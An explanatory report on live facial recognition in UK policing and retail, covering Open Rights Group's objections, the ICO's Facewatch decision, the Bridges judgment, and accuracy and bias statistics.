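# Jim Killock and Open Rights Group on facial recognition in UK shops and policing

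## What is live facial recognition, and who are Jim Killock and Open Rights Group?

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with those on a watchlist of people being sought. Police forces in England and Wales use it in streets and at large events to find wanted people, and some shops use it to spot people they suspect of stealing. Jim Killock is executive director of Open Rights Group (ORG), a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the technology, usually alongside other groups. When the Home Office opened a consultation on facial recognition in December 2025, no statute dealt specifically with it. The police relied on common law powers, which come from the courts, and on general laws about data protection, human rights and equality.

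### How the cameras work

When a shopper walks past a police van with a camera on its roof, software picks the face out of the video and measures its features. It converts the measurements into a set of numbers called a biometric template. The human rights organisation Liberty, in *Facial Recognition*, describes this as mapping distinct points of the face and giving the map a numbered code. The system then compares the shopper's template with the stored template for every photograph on the watchlist and works out how similar each pair is.

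The system raises an alert when a similarity score passes a set level, called the match threshold. If no score passes it, the shopper notices nothing. The system blurs the face and deletes the biometric data immediately, according to the Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If a score does pass, the system sends nearby officers the camera still and the watchlist photograph. An officer judges whether they show the same person before deciding whether to approach the shopper.

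The police delete the watchlist when the operation ends. They can keep pictures that trigger an alert slightly longer than the rest. McMillan (2026) reported in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, an article in a local newsletter, that Cambridgeshire Police delete these pictures straight after use or within 24 hours. The Independent reported the same promise from South Wales Police in 2023.

Somebody has to choose the threshold. Raising it means fewer false alerts, which are alerts for someone who is not the person on the watchlist, but more missed matches. Lowering it does the reverse. Suppose the system scores likeness from 0 to 100, and a passer-by scores 63 against the photograph of a wanted man. The system raises an alert if the threshold is 60 but not if it is 65. If the passer-by is the wanted man, the higher threshold misses him, but if he is somebody else, it prevents a false alert.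 Better software and clearer pictures can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

The Home Office leaves the balance to the police, who must consider their duty to treat people equally. Chief Inspector Scott Lloyd of South Wales Police discussed this discretion at a meeting in June 2023, which ORG wrote up in *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. Lloyd said that the software has settings at which testing detects no bias, but that the police might change them if they had an intelligence case for it, and accept lower accuracy to find a particular target.

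In two six-hour operations in Peterborough in May and June 2026, police scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of 579 and 577 people, according to McMillan's figures. The system raised ten alerts, about one for every 5,650 faces, and police confirmed nine of them as matches. A supporter of LFR can fairly take this as a sign of precision. ORG objects to the scanning of the roughly 56,500 faces that matched nobody, which the officer's check can't prevent because it comes after the scan.

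### Three police uses, and the shops

The police also use facial recognition in two other ways, and public debate often fails to distinguish the three. Retrospective facial recognition means comparing a stored image of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, a doorbell or social media, with a database of known faces after an event. Every force in England and Wales does this, and together they run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to a Home Office factsheet also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The database holds pictures police took of people on arrest, so it can include people without a conviction. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer review.

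In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a person with a handheld device and checks the face against a database on the spot. The Home Office presents it as a way to identify people who cannot or will not give their name, without taking them to a police station. In December 2025 only South Wales Police and Gwent Police were using it. The Metropolitan Police had 100 officers testing it on London's streets by 20 November 2026, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) noted in a statement criticising the trial.

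By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces were using LFR and a national rollout was planned, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. LFR starts with whoever is walking by, whereas a retrospective search starts with an incident and a picture of someone the police want to identify, and a handheld check starts with an officer dealing with a particular person. Most of ORG's criticism is about LFR because of this difference.

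Police and shops fill their watchlists differently. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, sets the categories for police LFR watchlists in national guidance. These include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Officers must review the list before each deployment. Liberty's advice page *Police use of facial recognition technology* also lists a vaguer group, people whose presence at a particular event causes "particular concern".

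A shop's watchlist contains people whom shops know or suspect to be thieves. Facewatch, a British company, supplies shops with live facial recognition and shared watchlists, so a shop can receive an alert about someone who has never caused it any trouble. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance does not apply outside law enforcement. Shops must instead follow data protection law, which is regulated by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office proposed to leave private users under these existing arrangements, although it would consider whether they should have regard to the new police rules. William Page of the University of Birmingham disagreed, and in *Two cameras, two rules* he proposed consistent standards for the police and private companies in public spaces.

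The separation is already weakening. In July 2026, Stan reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that the company would soon alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper entered a store. According to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), Facewatch was rolling out the software, Facewatch Live, by late November, and it can send people's photographs directly to the police without their knowledge.

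### Open Rights Group and its director

About 1,000 members, including the writer Cory Doctorow, founded ORG in 2005. In his slides *Data Protection Enforcement*, from about 2024, Killock said ORG had 11 staff and worked on privacy and free expression. ORG successfully challenged in court an exemption for immigration matters in UK data protection law. It also went to court after the ICO dropped ORG's complaint about the online advertising industry.

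The slides set out Killock's view of the ICO, which regulates the use of facial recognition in shops, though they do not discuss the technology itself. Individuals find it hard to go to court over misuse of their data, and the UK has no class action for such cases, so the law works only if the ICO enforces it, which Killock thought it mostly did not. All but two of its fines in the previous year concerned spam and marketing messages, and it answered most other problems, including serious failures by police forces, with a reprimand. Killock compared this to "Whack-a-Mole" and wanted enforcement that would make other organisations, including public bodies, take notice. On facial recognition itself, Killock appears in the record mostly as a director and signatory, for example of a July 2024 joint letter that appears in Statewatch's *UK call for serious meaningful protection from police facial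 recognition technology*.

Two other members of staff have been more visible on the subject. Sophia Akram, a programme manager, put ORG's case in May 2023, when South Wales Police used LFR at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff. Sara Chitseko, ORG's Pre-Crime Programme Manager, signed a coalition's August 2024 letter to the prime minister on ORG's behalf, published as ARTICLE 19's *Joint letter to Keir Starmer re expansion of facial recognition technology* (2024). ORG is also the secretariat for a cross-party group on digital rights in the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. The group heard from critics of LFR in February 2023 and from the police that June, when Lloyd called the technology a game changer.

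Chitseko's job title comes from Open Rights Group's campaign *End Pre-Crime*. ORG uses "pre-crime" to mean using technology and data to identify people whom the authorities believe to be at risk of committing crimes, and acting against them before they have done anything. It groups facial recognition with police gang matrices (databases of people whom police link to gangs), the mining of social media for evidence, and Prevent, the government's scheme for identifying people who might turn to terrorism. ORG argues that all of them undermine the presumption of innocence and deepen existing discrimination in the justice system. It asks for openness, scrutiny and a moratorium on policing technology that makes such discrimination worse.

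LFR fits this label less well than the others do. A Prevent referral is about what someone might do, whereas a man with an outstanding warrant is on a watchlist because of something that has already happened. The label better suits looser police categories, such as people who pose a risk of harm, and it best suits shop watchlists of suspected thieves. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, has called Facewatch's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system". At the June 2023 meeting, ORG linked LFR to Prevent more directly by asking whether people referred to Prevent could end up on LFR watchlists.

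ORG has mostly argued its case, brought people together and signed letters, while other groups have brought the main challenges. Big Brother Watch made the 2022 complaint to the ICO about Southern Co-op and Facewatch, which people sometimes credit to ORG. It also took the Metropolitan Police to court after a misidentification, as Biometric Update reported in *Rights groups push back on UK police use of facial recognition*. Liberty represented Ed Bridges, the Cardiff campaigner who won the 2020 Court of Appeal judgment against South Wales Police. Privacy International coordinated a large open letter, which Statewatch (2021) published.

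### The argument from principle

Akram's article, End Pre-Crime and the letters that ORG has signed add up to an argument with four premises:

1. An LFR camera scans everyone who passes, before the police suspect them of anything.
2. The people it scans have not consented.
3. Its errors fall unevenly, and young Black men in particular bear them.
4. Once people regard LFR as normal, its use spreads.

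The conclusion is that people should be able to walk down a street without a camera checking who they are, so the police should stop using live facial recognition there.

ORG and the Home Office agree that the cameras scan everyone, but they disagree about what that means. In August 2026 ORG and seven other groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police asking it to halt its plans for LFR. Collings (2026) summed up their view in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, writing that LFR "treats everyone as a suspect". The Home Office replies that the police are looking only for the people on a specific list. This reply has some merit, since a constable who watches a crowd for one familiar face also looks at everybody, and few people would feel accused.

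ORG has to answer that a facial template differs from a glance. In Open Rights Group's *Don’t use Beyonce to normalise live facial recognition*, Akram asked readers to consider "being fingerprinted as you go to the shops". Open Rights Group's *UK Facial Recognition* reports that Bridges had made a similar comparison at the Senedd group's February meeting, imagining officers fingerprinting people on the high street on the off chance of finding a wanted criminal. Bridges argued that the map of a face is closer to a fingerprint than to a picture.

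The law partly supports the comparison. A 1984 Act sets out when the police may take and keep a suspect's fingerprints, and the Home Office concedes that the rules for facial images leave more room for discretion and lack the same statutory oversight. But fingerprinting also involves stopping and handling a person, and it usually leaves a record. LFR does none of this to people who trigger no alert, so the comparison is persuasive partly because of features that LFR lacks. However, LFR can scan so many people because it doesn't have to stop them, whereas no police force could take 56,000 sets of fingerprints in twelve hours.

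The claim about consent depends on the same comparison. The police put up signs and post on social media before a deployment. This tells people about the scan but does not ask their permission, and somebody who has to use that street cannot easily refuse. But the police do not ask permission for ordinary CCTV either, so the lack of consent is a serious complaint only if a face template deserves the kind of protection that fingerprints get.

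One premise, that the technology makes more errors for some groups than for others, could stop being true with better software or a better setting. Akram wrote that accuracy falls for people of colour and young people, while the Home Office cites tests that found no significant difference at the settings police use. Akram treated the objection in principle as separate, and the rest of the argument would hold even if the system were perfect. EFF, the American digital rights group that also signed the Nottinghamshire letter, has said explicitly that it would oppose the technology even at 100% accuracy.

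In 2023, when the police used LFR mainly at special events, Akram called its spread a "slippery slope" and warned that any public camera might one day have it. Much of this has come true. Besides the 13 police forces, at least two local councils now scan faces in real time. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that Preston and North Tyneside each operated more than 100 such cameras, partly to tackle anti-social behaviour.

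But a slippery slope is a claim about causes, and the evidence for it is thinner. Ministers were already urging police forces to adopt LFR in 2023, and the Home Office has since paid for more of it and says it wants more forces to use it. That policy could explain most of the growth in police use, even if public familiarity with the technology played no part. Familiarity may still explain why so few people object. In the Home Office's own survey, two in three people supported police use of facial recognition, but a single survey cannot show whether they would have said the same before they got used to the vans.

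## Who challenged facial recognition in shops, and what did the regulator decide?

Big Brother Watch, not ORG, brought the main challenge to facial recognition in British shops (Big Brother Watch, 2022). In July 2022 its director, Silkie Carlo, complained to the ICO about the supermarket chain Southern Co-op and its supplier, Facewatch. The data rights firm AWO prepared the case. ORG's contribution has been to criticise the ICO, which decided the complaint.

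Privacy International questioned Southern Co-op in December 2020, after a report that the chain had completed a successful trial of Facewatch. In *Cooperating With Who?!* (2020), the group worried that people buying essential goods would have no choice but to accept a face scan. It asked whether Southern Co-op had reviewed the effect on privacy, whether the chain thought the law was clear enough, and whether Facewatch had agreed to share data with any police force. The group had evidence that Facewatch was offering police forces a connection to its network. Southern Co-op replied within weeks, but Privacy International thought the answer was inadequate and asked the chain to publish its impact assessment and name the shops involved.

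By July 2022 the cameras were in 35 shops, in London and six other places across the south of England.

### How a shopper got onto the watchlist

If a guard in one of the 35 shops saw a man leave without paying for a bottle of whisky, a staff member chosen by the shop could upload a report to Facewatch with his picture, usually from CCTV. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post that draws on the complaint, says each entry included the date of the offence, a photograph, a short summary and, if known, a name. Staff could report incidents up to two years old. When the man next came in, the system alerted staff, who would ask him to leave if they had banned him, or otherwise offer him help so that he knew they had noticed him.

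The complaint said Facewatch shared alerts with other businesses within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. A circle with a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, roughly an eighth of England. In its published reply, Facewatch did not dispute the distances but said it shared pictures only of "witnessed and evidenced offenders".

The two sides disagreed most about what counted as evidence. A shop could add someone to the watchlist without a police report, a charge or a conviction. According to the complaint, the reasons staff could choose from included verbal abuse and "urban explorer", neither of which is necessarily a crime. Facewatch answered that it required documented evidence of a crime and a digitally signed witness statement. Both accounts could be largely true. A staff member who signs a statement commits to a version of events, but nobody independent tests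 it, and the accused person does not get to reply.

Big Brother Watch and Southern Co-op also disagreed about how long people stayed on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch said it was up to two years, while Southern Co-op told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that it was one year from the last offence for which there was evidence. For shoppers on no watchlist, Facewatch said that it deleted the biometric template immediately and kept ordinary CCTV stills for five days, whereas most CCTV operators keep footage for 30. Big Brother Watch, citing Facewatch's own documents, said that the company might keep these pictures to improve its system. Facewatch said this was untrue.

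### The legal argument

Data protection law gives biometric data extra protection when an organisation uses it to identify people. AWO's solicitor, Alex Lawrence-Archer, argued that such high-risk processing needs a strong justification, and said it was "not at all clear" that Facewatch and Southern Co-op had one. The system made a biometric profile of every visitor to find a few suspects. Southern Co-op did not tell people when it put them on the watchlist, which made it hard for them to object. Lawrence-Archer also saw significant risks of bias and inaccuracy.

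Southern Co-op said it used the cameras to protect its staff and customers, only in a limited number of high-risk shops and with signs on display. It said their use was justified as long as they continued to prevent violent attacks. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said retailers had come to the company after CCTV, guards, tagging and the police had failed them.

Facewatch also relied on the Bridges judgment. The Court of Appeal had found the intrusion on passers-by negligible because the police system discarded their data almost immediately, and Facewatch said its own system did the same. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about scanning everyone, but it doesn't apply to people on the watchlist, whose data Facewatch keeps. The court also held the police's use unlawful on other grounds, including that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for, and shop staff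 arguably had even more discretion than the police.

Facewatch had the stronger argument on accuracy. Big Brother Watch had cited its finding that 87% of matches in the Metropolitan Police's trials were wrong. Facewatch replied that the figure was more than four years old, concerned the police, and did not measure the accuracy of the software Facewatch used, which came from two American companies whose algorithms had done well in independent tests.

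### What the ICO found

The ICO (2023) closed its investigation with a letter to Facewatch dated 28 March 2023. It had concluded that the company failed to balance its own interests and those of its customers against the rights of individuals, and it listed the provisions that Facewatch had breached:

- Article 5(1)(a) of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law: use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently.
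- Article 5(1)(b): collect it for specific purposes and keep to them.
- Article 5(1)(e): keep it no longer than necessary.
- Article 6: have a lawful basis for using it.
- Article 9: meet extra conditions for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone.
- Article 10: respect the limits on using data about crimes and convictions.
- Recital 38: give children's data specific protection.
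- Schedule 1, Part 2, paragraph 10 of the Data Protection Act 2018: meet the conditions for using sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts.

SmarterArticles counts eight breaches, but one is of a recital, which explains the law and imposes no duty of its own, so seven is more accurate. The last item is awkward for Facewatch because the company had published an opinion from a barrister, Dean Armstrong QC, that its work was necessary to prevent crime, could not depend on consent and was in the substantial public interest, which are the tests in paragraph 10.

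The ICO had set out these conclusions in a letter to Facewatch on 9 February 2022, more than five months before the complaint. Big Brother Watch (2023) wrote that the ICO announced an investigation after the complaint and that the outcome vindicated it. The announcement may have come after the complaint, but the inquiry was already well under way. The complaint could still have influenced the inquiry, since the ICO sent Facewatch a further request for information in September 2022. The February letter also undercuts Facewatch's public reply to the complaint, that it operated "in full adherence with the law". Facewatch had responded to the ICO in March 2022 and may have thought the problems solved, but the regulator was still investigating.

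Even so, the ICO took no regulatory action. It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest and that the law allows companies to use biometric data for it, but objected to how Facewatch did so. Stephen Bonner (2023), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, wrote in a blog post that the regulator had given Facewatch time to address its concerns. The company had reduced the data it collected by focusing on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences. It had also appointed a data protection officer and promised to keep vulnerable people off the watchlist. The ICO redacted the fuller list of changes when it released the closure letter, so outsiders cannot check each one.

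Facewatch treated the decision as an endorsement. It announced that the judgment "Clears the Way for Facewatch", claimed that the ICO had found it fully compliant, and put the ICO's logo on banners at a trade event. The ICO asked it to correct the statement and remove the logo. On 22 May a paragraph was added to Bonner's post, stating that the decision covered specific points of law at one moment and was "not a blanket approval of Facewatch". In the original post, Bonner had warned other businesses that each new use needed its own justification.

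The ICO checked Facewatch's account through site visits and interviews, but its decision depended partly on improvements that the company had yet to finish. The ICO could have been stricter. Spain's regulator, working under closely related law, had fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million in 2021 for using live facial recognition, which it found neither necessary nor proportionate. The ICO told Facewatch that it would return to the matter if anyone reported further incidents.

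### ORG's quarrel with the regulator

On 4 June 2024 a group of British organisations wrote to retailers, including some that did not use Facewatch, asking them to commit to keeping live facial recognition out of their shops. A teenager had recently sued Facewatch and the discount chain Home Bargains after staff wrongly accused her of shoplifting, searched her and removed her from the shop. Privacy International, in *Joint letter to UK retailers regarding the potential use of facial recognition* (2024), announced that it had signed the letter but did not name the other signatories, so the announcement does not show whether ORG signed. Killock did sign the July letter that Statewatch published, which covered private as well as police use.

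ORG's more distinctive argument is that the ICO does too little to enforce data protection law. Its *Alternative ICO Annual Report*, published in late 2024 and summarised in *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, found the regulator overly cautious and especially reluctant to fine public bodies. In one case, Thames Valley Police disclosed information that led suspects to a witness's address. The witness had to move house, and the ICO reprimanded the force. Killock said that the ICO's reluctance to act "is not working".

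Neither that summary nor Killock's conference slides on enforcement mention Facewatch or facial recognition, and most of their examples come from the public sector, so they are not ORG's verdict on the Southern Co-op case. ORG's most relevant finding was that the ICO had done very little work on complex problems in the private sector, such as profiling and artificial intelligence. The Facewatch inquiry is partly a counterexample, because the ICO spent more than a year on such a problem and obtained changes.

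ORG's experience with Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a closer parallel. ORG staff complained about Meta's plan to use people's posts to develop AI. The ICO closed the complaints after it had "engaged" with Meta, and refused to tell ORG what the two had discussed. In both cases the regulator negotiated with a company in private, accepted changes and took no formal action. The people who had complained could not fully judge the result and had little hope of overturning it. In his slides, Killock suggests a way to challenge ICO enforcement decisions without judicial review, the court procedure for contesting decisions by public bodies. Big Brother Watch could have used such a route in 2023.

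The ICO would answer that its approach works. Bonner argued that crime prevention benefits the public, that the law allows for it, and that Facewatch improved its product after the regulator raised concerns. A fine might have taken longer and changed less. When the Home Office announced its plans for new rules, the ICO said that facial recognition "does not operate in a legal vacuum", in a statement reproduced in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*. But Killock's complaint was about weak enforcement, not missing law, and the growth of facial recognition in shops since 2023 gives little sign that the Facewatch decision discouraged anyone.

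### More cameras, and more mistakes

Sainsbury's, the country's second-largest supermarket chain, began an eight-week trial of Facewatch in two shops in September 2025. Big Brother Watch (2025) identified them as a superstore in Sydenham, south London, and a small branch in Bath. Biometric Update reported that the chain, encouraged by the early results, added five more London shops. According to SmarterArticles, by late 2026 it was expanding from 55 shops to more than 200, a total it aimed to reach by Christmas. Asda and Iceland also began trials of live facial recognition in 2025.

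Tesco used a different method in a 40-shop trial. Staff sent CCTV footage of thefts and serious incidents to a security centre, where trained reviewers could run facial recognition on still images. Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) describes the planned expansion. Carlo condemned the plan as "daily digital ID checks just to go to the supermarket". That description fits Sainsbury's better, as long as Tesco continues to run only retrospective searches, as it did in the trial.

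Retailers have a serious case. Sainsbury's reported a 46% fall in logged incidents, which would matter a great deal to people who face threats at work. However, the figure does not show how similar shops without cameras fared over the same months, and a shop that gets cameras after a bad spell might have improved anyway. Facewatch's alerts rose from 252,943 in 2024 to 516,739 in 2025, and Asian Trader (2026), a trade magazine, reported a daily average of 1,643 in the first half of 2026. These counts are harder to interpret because the rise may largely reflect more shops with cameras. The alerts suggest that many suspected offenders keep coming back, which supports the retailers' claim that repeat offenders are a large part of the problem. They also suggest that being on the watchlist often fails to keep people away.

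Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. If this means two in every 10,000 alerts are wrong, it implies about 100 false alerts in 2025. But the company judges its own matches, and the figure would leave out some of the worst mistakes.

In April 2025 staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that on that visit he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats and paid for it. In February 2026 staff at a Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, 67, to put everything down and leave. Clayton had to formally request his data to find out that someone had wrongly linked him to a theft. The software seems to have recognised both men correctly, but the accusations were false, so a higher match threshold would have made no difference. Long's watchlist entry is also hard to reconcile with Facewatch's assurance to the ICO that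 it concentrates on repeat offenders and significant offences. Big Brother Watch complained to the regulator on his behalf.

Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London threw out Warren Rajah after the system raised an alert about a different customer. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to prove he was not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's and Facewatch blamed human error rather than the technology, as Facewatch also did in Long's case. This may be accurate, but shops rely on staff to write the entries and act on the alerts, so staff mistakes add to the errors customers experience. In August 2026 Sainsbury's suspended the system at another London shop after Matt Arnold was wrongly identified by the system and ejected, according to the OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026).

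Nobody has published an independent count of such cases. Carlo says hundreds of people have been wrongly blacklisted. That would be a small fraction of half a million alerts, but for the person affected it can mean that several local shops treat them as a thief.

### The police link and the promised code

In 2026 Facewatch openly built the connection to the police that Privacy International had asked about in 2020. On 23 October it started live tests of Facewatch Live, a platform that assembles incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into case files for participating police forces. Facewatch declined to say which forces were taking part.

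Carlo warned that officers could search thousands of shop photographs for a match to a grainy CCTV image, with little context or oversight. Big Brother Watch's statement on the platform cited an ICO investigation of a similar system at the Metropolitan Police. Officers there had used the system without authorisation and unlawfully shared personal information about three children.

The platform still has some merit. The Metropolitan Police ran its own pilot of evidence-sharing technology with retailers, which it credits with 482 charges. A charge gives the accused a chance to answer the evidence in court, which a private watchlist does not. But police might treat a shop's unproven suspicion as fact, particularly when Facewatch's planned instant alerts leave them only seconds to consider it.

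The government has moved towards regulating facial recognition in shops. Its December 2025 consultation concentrated on law enforcement, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (BSCC), an official watchdog, objected that this would leave out equally intrusive work by private companies. On 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime, including shops. They said the code would ensure responsible use that complements police work. They did not say what evidence a shop would need before adding someone to a watchlist, whether it would have to tell that person, or who would enforce the code.

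## What does Open Rights Group object to in police use, and does the evidence support it?

Ed Bridges took South Wales Police to court because he believed it had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three points. The force's use of live facial recognition breached the right to privacy because its policies left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where to put the cameras. Its data protection impact assessment was deficient for the same reason. The force had also failed in its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

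The judges did not find that LFR is unlawful in itself, that the police need an Act of Parliament before using it, or that the software is biased. They rejected Bridges' argument that the scans were disproportionate, because the effect on him was negligible. This left the police free to rewrite their rules. According to Open Rights Group, Chief Inspector Lloyd later pointed to an amended surveillance camera code, new force policies and national guidance from the College of Policing.

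### Cardiff in 2023

South Wales Police had resumed using LFR by the time Beyoncé played in Cardiff on 17 May 2023. BBC News' *Cardiff Beyoncé concert* reported that the cameras were there to find people wanted for "priority offences". In her article for Open Rights Group, Sophia Akram was surprised that the force had resumed using LFR so soon after Bridges, on the strength of a single study. She also argued that the police must show each deployment is necessary and proportionate.

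The return is less surprising if one reads the Bridges judgment as a list of faults to correct. Akram's doubts about whether the cameras achieve much are better supported. According to voice.cymru's *Smile you’re on camera*, scans of hundreds of thousands of faces at Cardiff concerts produced one positive alert and no arrest.

The Senedd group, which had discussed the Bridges ruling in February, heard the police's case for LFR on 28 June. Lloyd said South Wales Police had deployed it 70 times and made 75 arrests, with no false arrests. He knew of no complaints about the technology apart from two court cases. Lee Jones, chief executive of the office that oversees the force, said the force had chosen a Harry Styles concert because the young crowd might attract sex offenders, the event might be a terrorist target, and missing people might turn up.

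The claim of "no false arrests" can be true even if false alerts have led officers to stop and question the wrong people before letting them go.

When ORG asked about Prevent and watchlists, it argued that Prevent already flags many people wrongly and that race affects who gets referred. ORG's account of the meeting doesn't include a police answer, and there is no evidence that the police have used Prevent referrals for watchlists. Still, better software cannot correct mistakes in a watchlist, and a more accurate camera will more reliably find the people listed by mistake.

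Police watchlists can be broad. When Northamptonshire Police used LFR at the 2023 British Grand Prix, only 234 of the 790 people on its watchlist were wanted for arrest, according to figures in Big Brother Watch's *Stop Facial Recognition*. The force had said it would use the cameras to combat "unlawful protest". At the Senedd meeting, Lloyd did not rule out using LFR at protests in Wales, and by September 2026 the Home Secretary was urging police chiefs to use it at protests.

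### One in 60,000, or nine in ten?

The meeting also included a dispute about accuracy. The police figure was one false alert for every 60,000 faces. Madeleine Stone of Big Brother Watch called this misleading and said that 90% of matches had been false. Before the concert, Big Brother Watch's *Use of facial recognition surveillance at Beyonce gig an outrage say campaigners* (2023) had given nearly the same percentage and attributed it to the force's own statistics.

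Both figures can be true. Suppose 600,000 people walk past a camera and the system raises 11 alerts, ten of them wrong. That is one mistake per 60,000 faces, but 91% of the alerts are wrong. If 90 wanted people walked past instead of one, and the system recognised them all while making the same ten mistakes, the rate per face would still be one in 60,000, but only 10% of the alerts would be wrong.

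| | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Per face | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, one wanted person | 600,000 | 11 | 10 | 1 in 60,000 | 91% |
| Example, 90 wanted people | 600,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 in 60,000 | 10% |
| London, January to August 2026 | about 4.0 million | about 2,370 | 13 | about 1 in 300,000 | about 0.5% |

The per-face figure measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by wrongly, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. Stone rejected the police figure for a different reason, that watchlists include people who should not be on them. That is a fair complaint, but it does not justify replacing one in 60,000 with 90%.

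The London row adds up the entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). On these figures, the 90% claim is badly out of date, at least for London. But the police decide for themselves which alerts were false, and sometimes they never stop the person to check. The log also cannot include a count of the wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

The one in 60,000 figure agrees with a result from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, which tested the software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. But the NPL obtained it with a watchlist of 1,000 people. With 10,000 people on the list, the rate rose to one in 6,000, because each passer-by had ten times as many chances to resemble somebody. So Stone was right to warn that longer lists make errors more likely. Most of London's lists in 2026 had between 17,000 and 19,000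 people, yet its recorded error rate was far lower. One likely reason is that the Met sets its match threshold at 0.64, whereas those NPL figures are for 0.6.

### Who bears the errors

In a study published in 2023, the NPL placed about 400 volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups among crowds passing police cameras, then measured how often the software recognised those on a watchlist and how often it picked out the wrong person. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. The NPL found no statistically significant difference in errors between ethnic groups at that threshold or above, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly matched Black volunteers more often than white or Asian ones.

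This supports the police claim that they can choose a fair setting, but at high thresholds the software makes so few mistakes that a test of this size could detect only large differences between groups. Lloyd also told the Senedd group that the technology was less accurate with younger people, and Stone said the study showed that young Black women were most at risk of mismatches.

Results from street use look worse. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met's cameras wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them Black. The Met called the imbalance statistically insignificant, but that holds only if Black people made up a very large share of those scanned. If 30% were Black and mistakes fell at random, eight or more of the ten would be Black in only about one in 600 years with ten false alerts. If half were Black,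 it would happen in about one in 18.

The software could produce this result even if it recognised Black faces as accurately as other faces. An innocent person triggers an alert by resembling someone on the list, so a list with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more chances of a false alert. A higher threshold would reduce the number of false alerts, but those that remained could still mainly affect Black people.

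The clearest evidence of bias concerns retrospective searches, which use different software. In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL tests of the system that police forces use to search the Police National Database. At one of the lower settings, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

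The Guardian reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold on the old system to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Lloyd had described much the same trade-off to the Senedd group. The episode also suggests that ORG's claim about unequal errors is strongest for the kind of facial recognition it has criticised least.

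### London

No British force uses LFR more than the Metropolitan Police. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. LFR wrongly flagged ten people, none of whom was arrested as a result. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for under five minutes. The force made about 1,230 LFR arrests in the first eight months of 2026.

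These are substantial results, and they show that the cameras do catch people in London. But only about half of the alerts in 2026 led to an arrest, although nearly all of them identified the right person. Some of the other alerts were for people under court orders, such as sex offenders whose conditions officers wanted to check. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has questioned the emphasis on dangerous offenders. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), she argued that the Met mainly uses LFR to arrest people for theft, does not use it to find missing people, and has put children on watchlists.

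Other police deployments have led to far fewer arrests. According to Big Brother Watch, West Yorkshire Police scanned over 31,000 faces in late 2025 and made one arrest. A British Transport Police trial at London stations cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 people. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that it led to one false match and no arrests. That false match rate is excellent, but it didn't make the trial useful.

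From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, instead of using a van. Over 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to extend the method to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

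ORG has played a modest direct part in the London dispute. In August 2025 it and ten other groups asked the Met not to use LFR at Notting Hill Carnival, in a letter announced by Big Brother Watch (2025). The Met went ahead, made 61 arrests, and returned with more cameras in 2026. Over two days that year it scanned about 293,000 faces, made 129 arrests and confirmed one false alert. The Met can reasonably call that a success, but to the groups it meant that a celebration of Caribbean and Black British culture had become one of the most heavily scanned events in the country.

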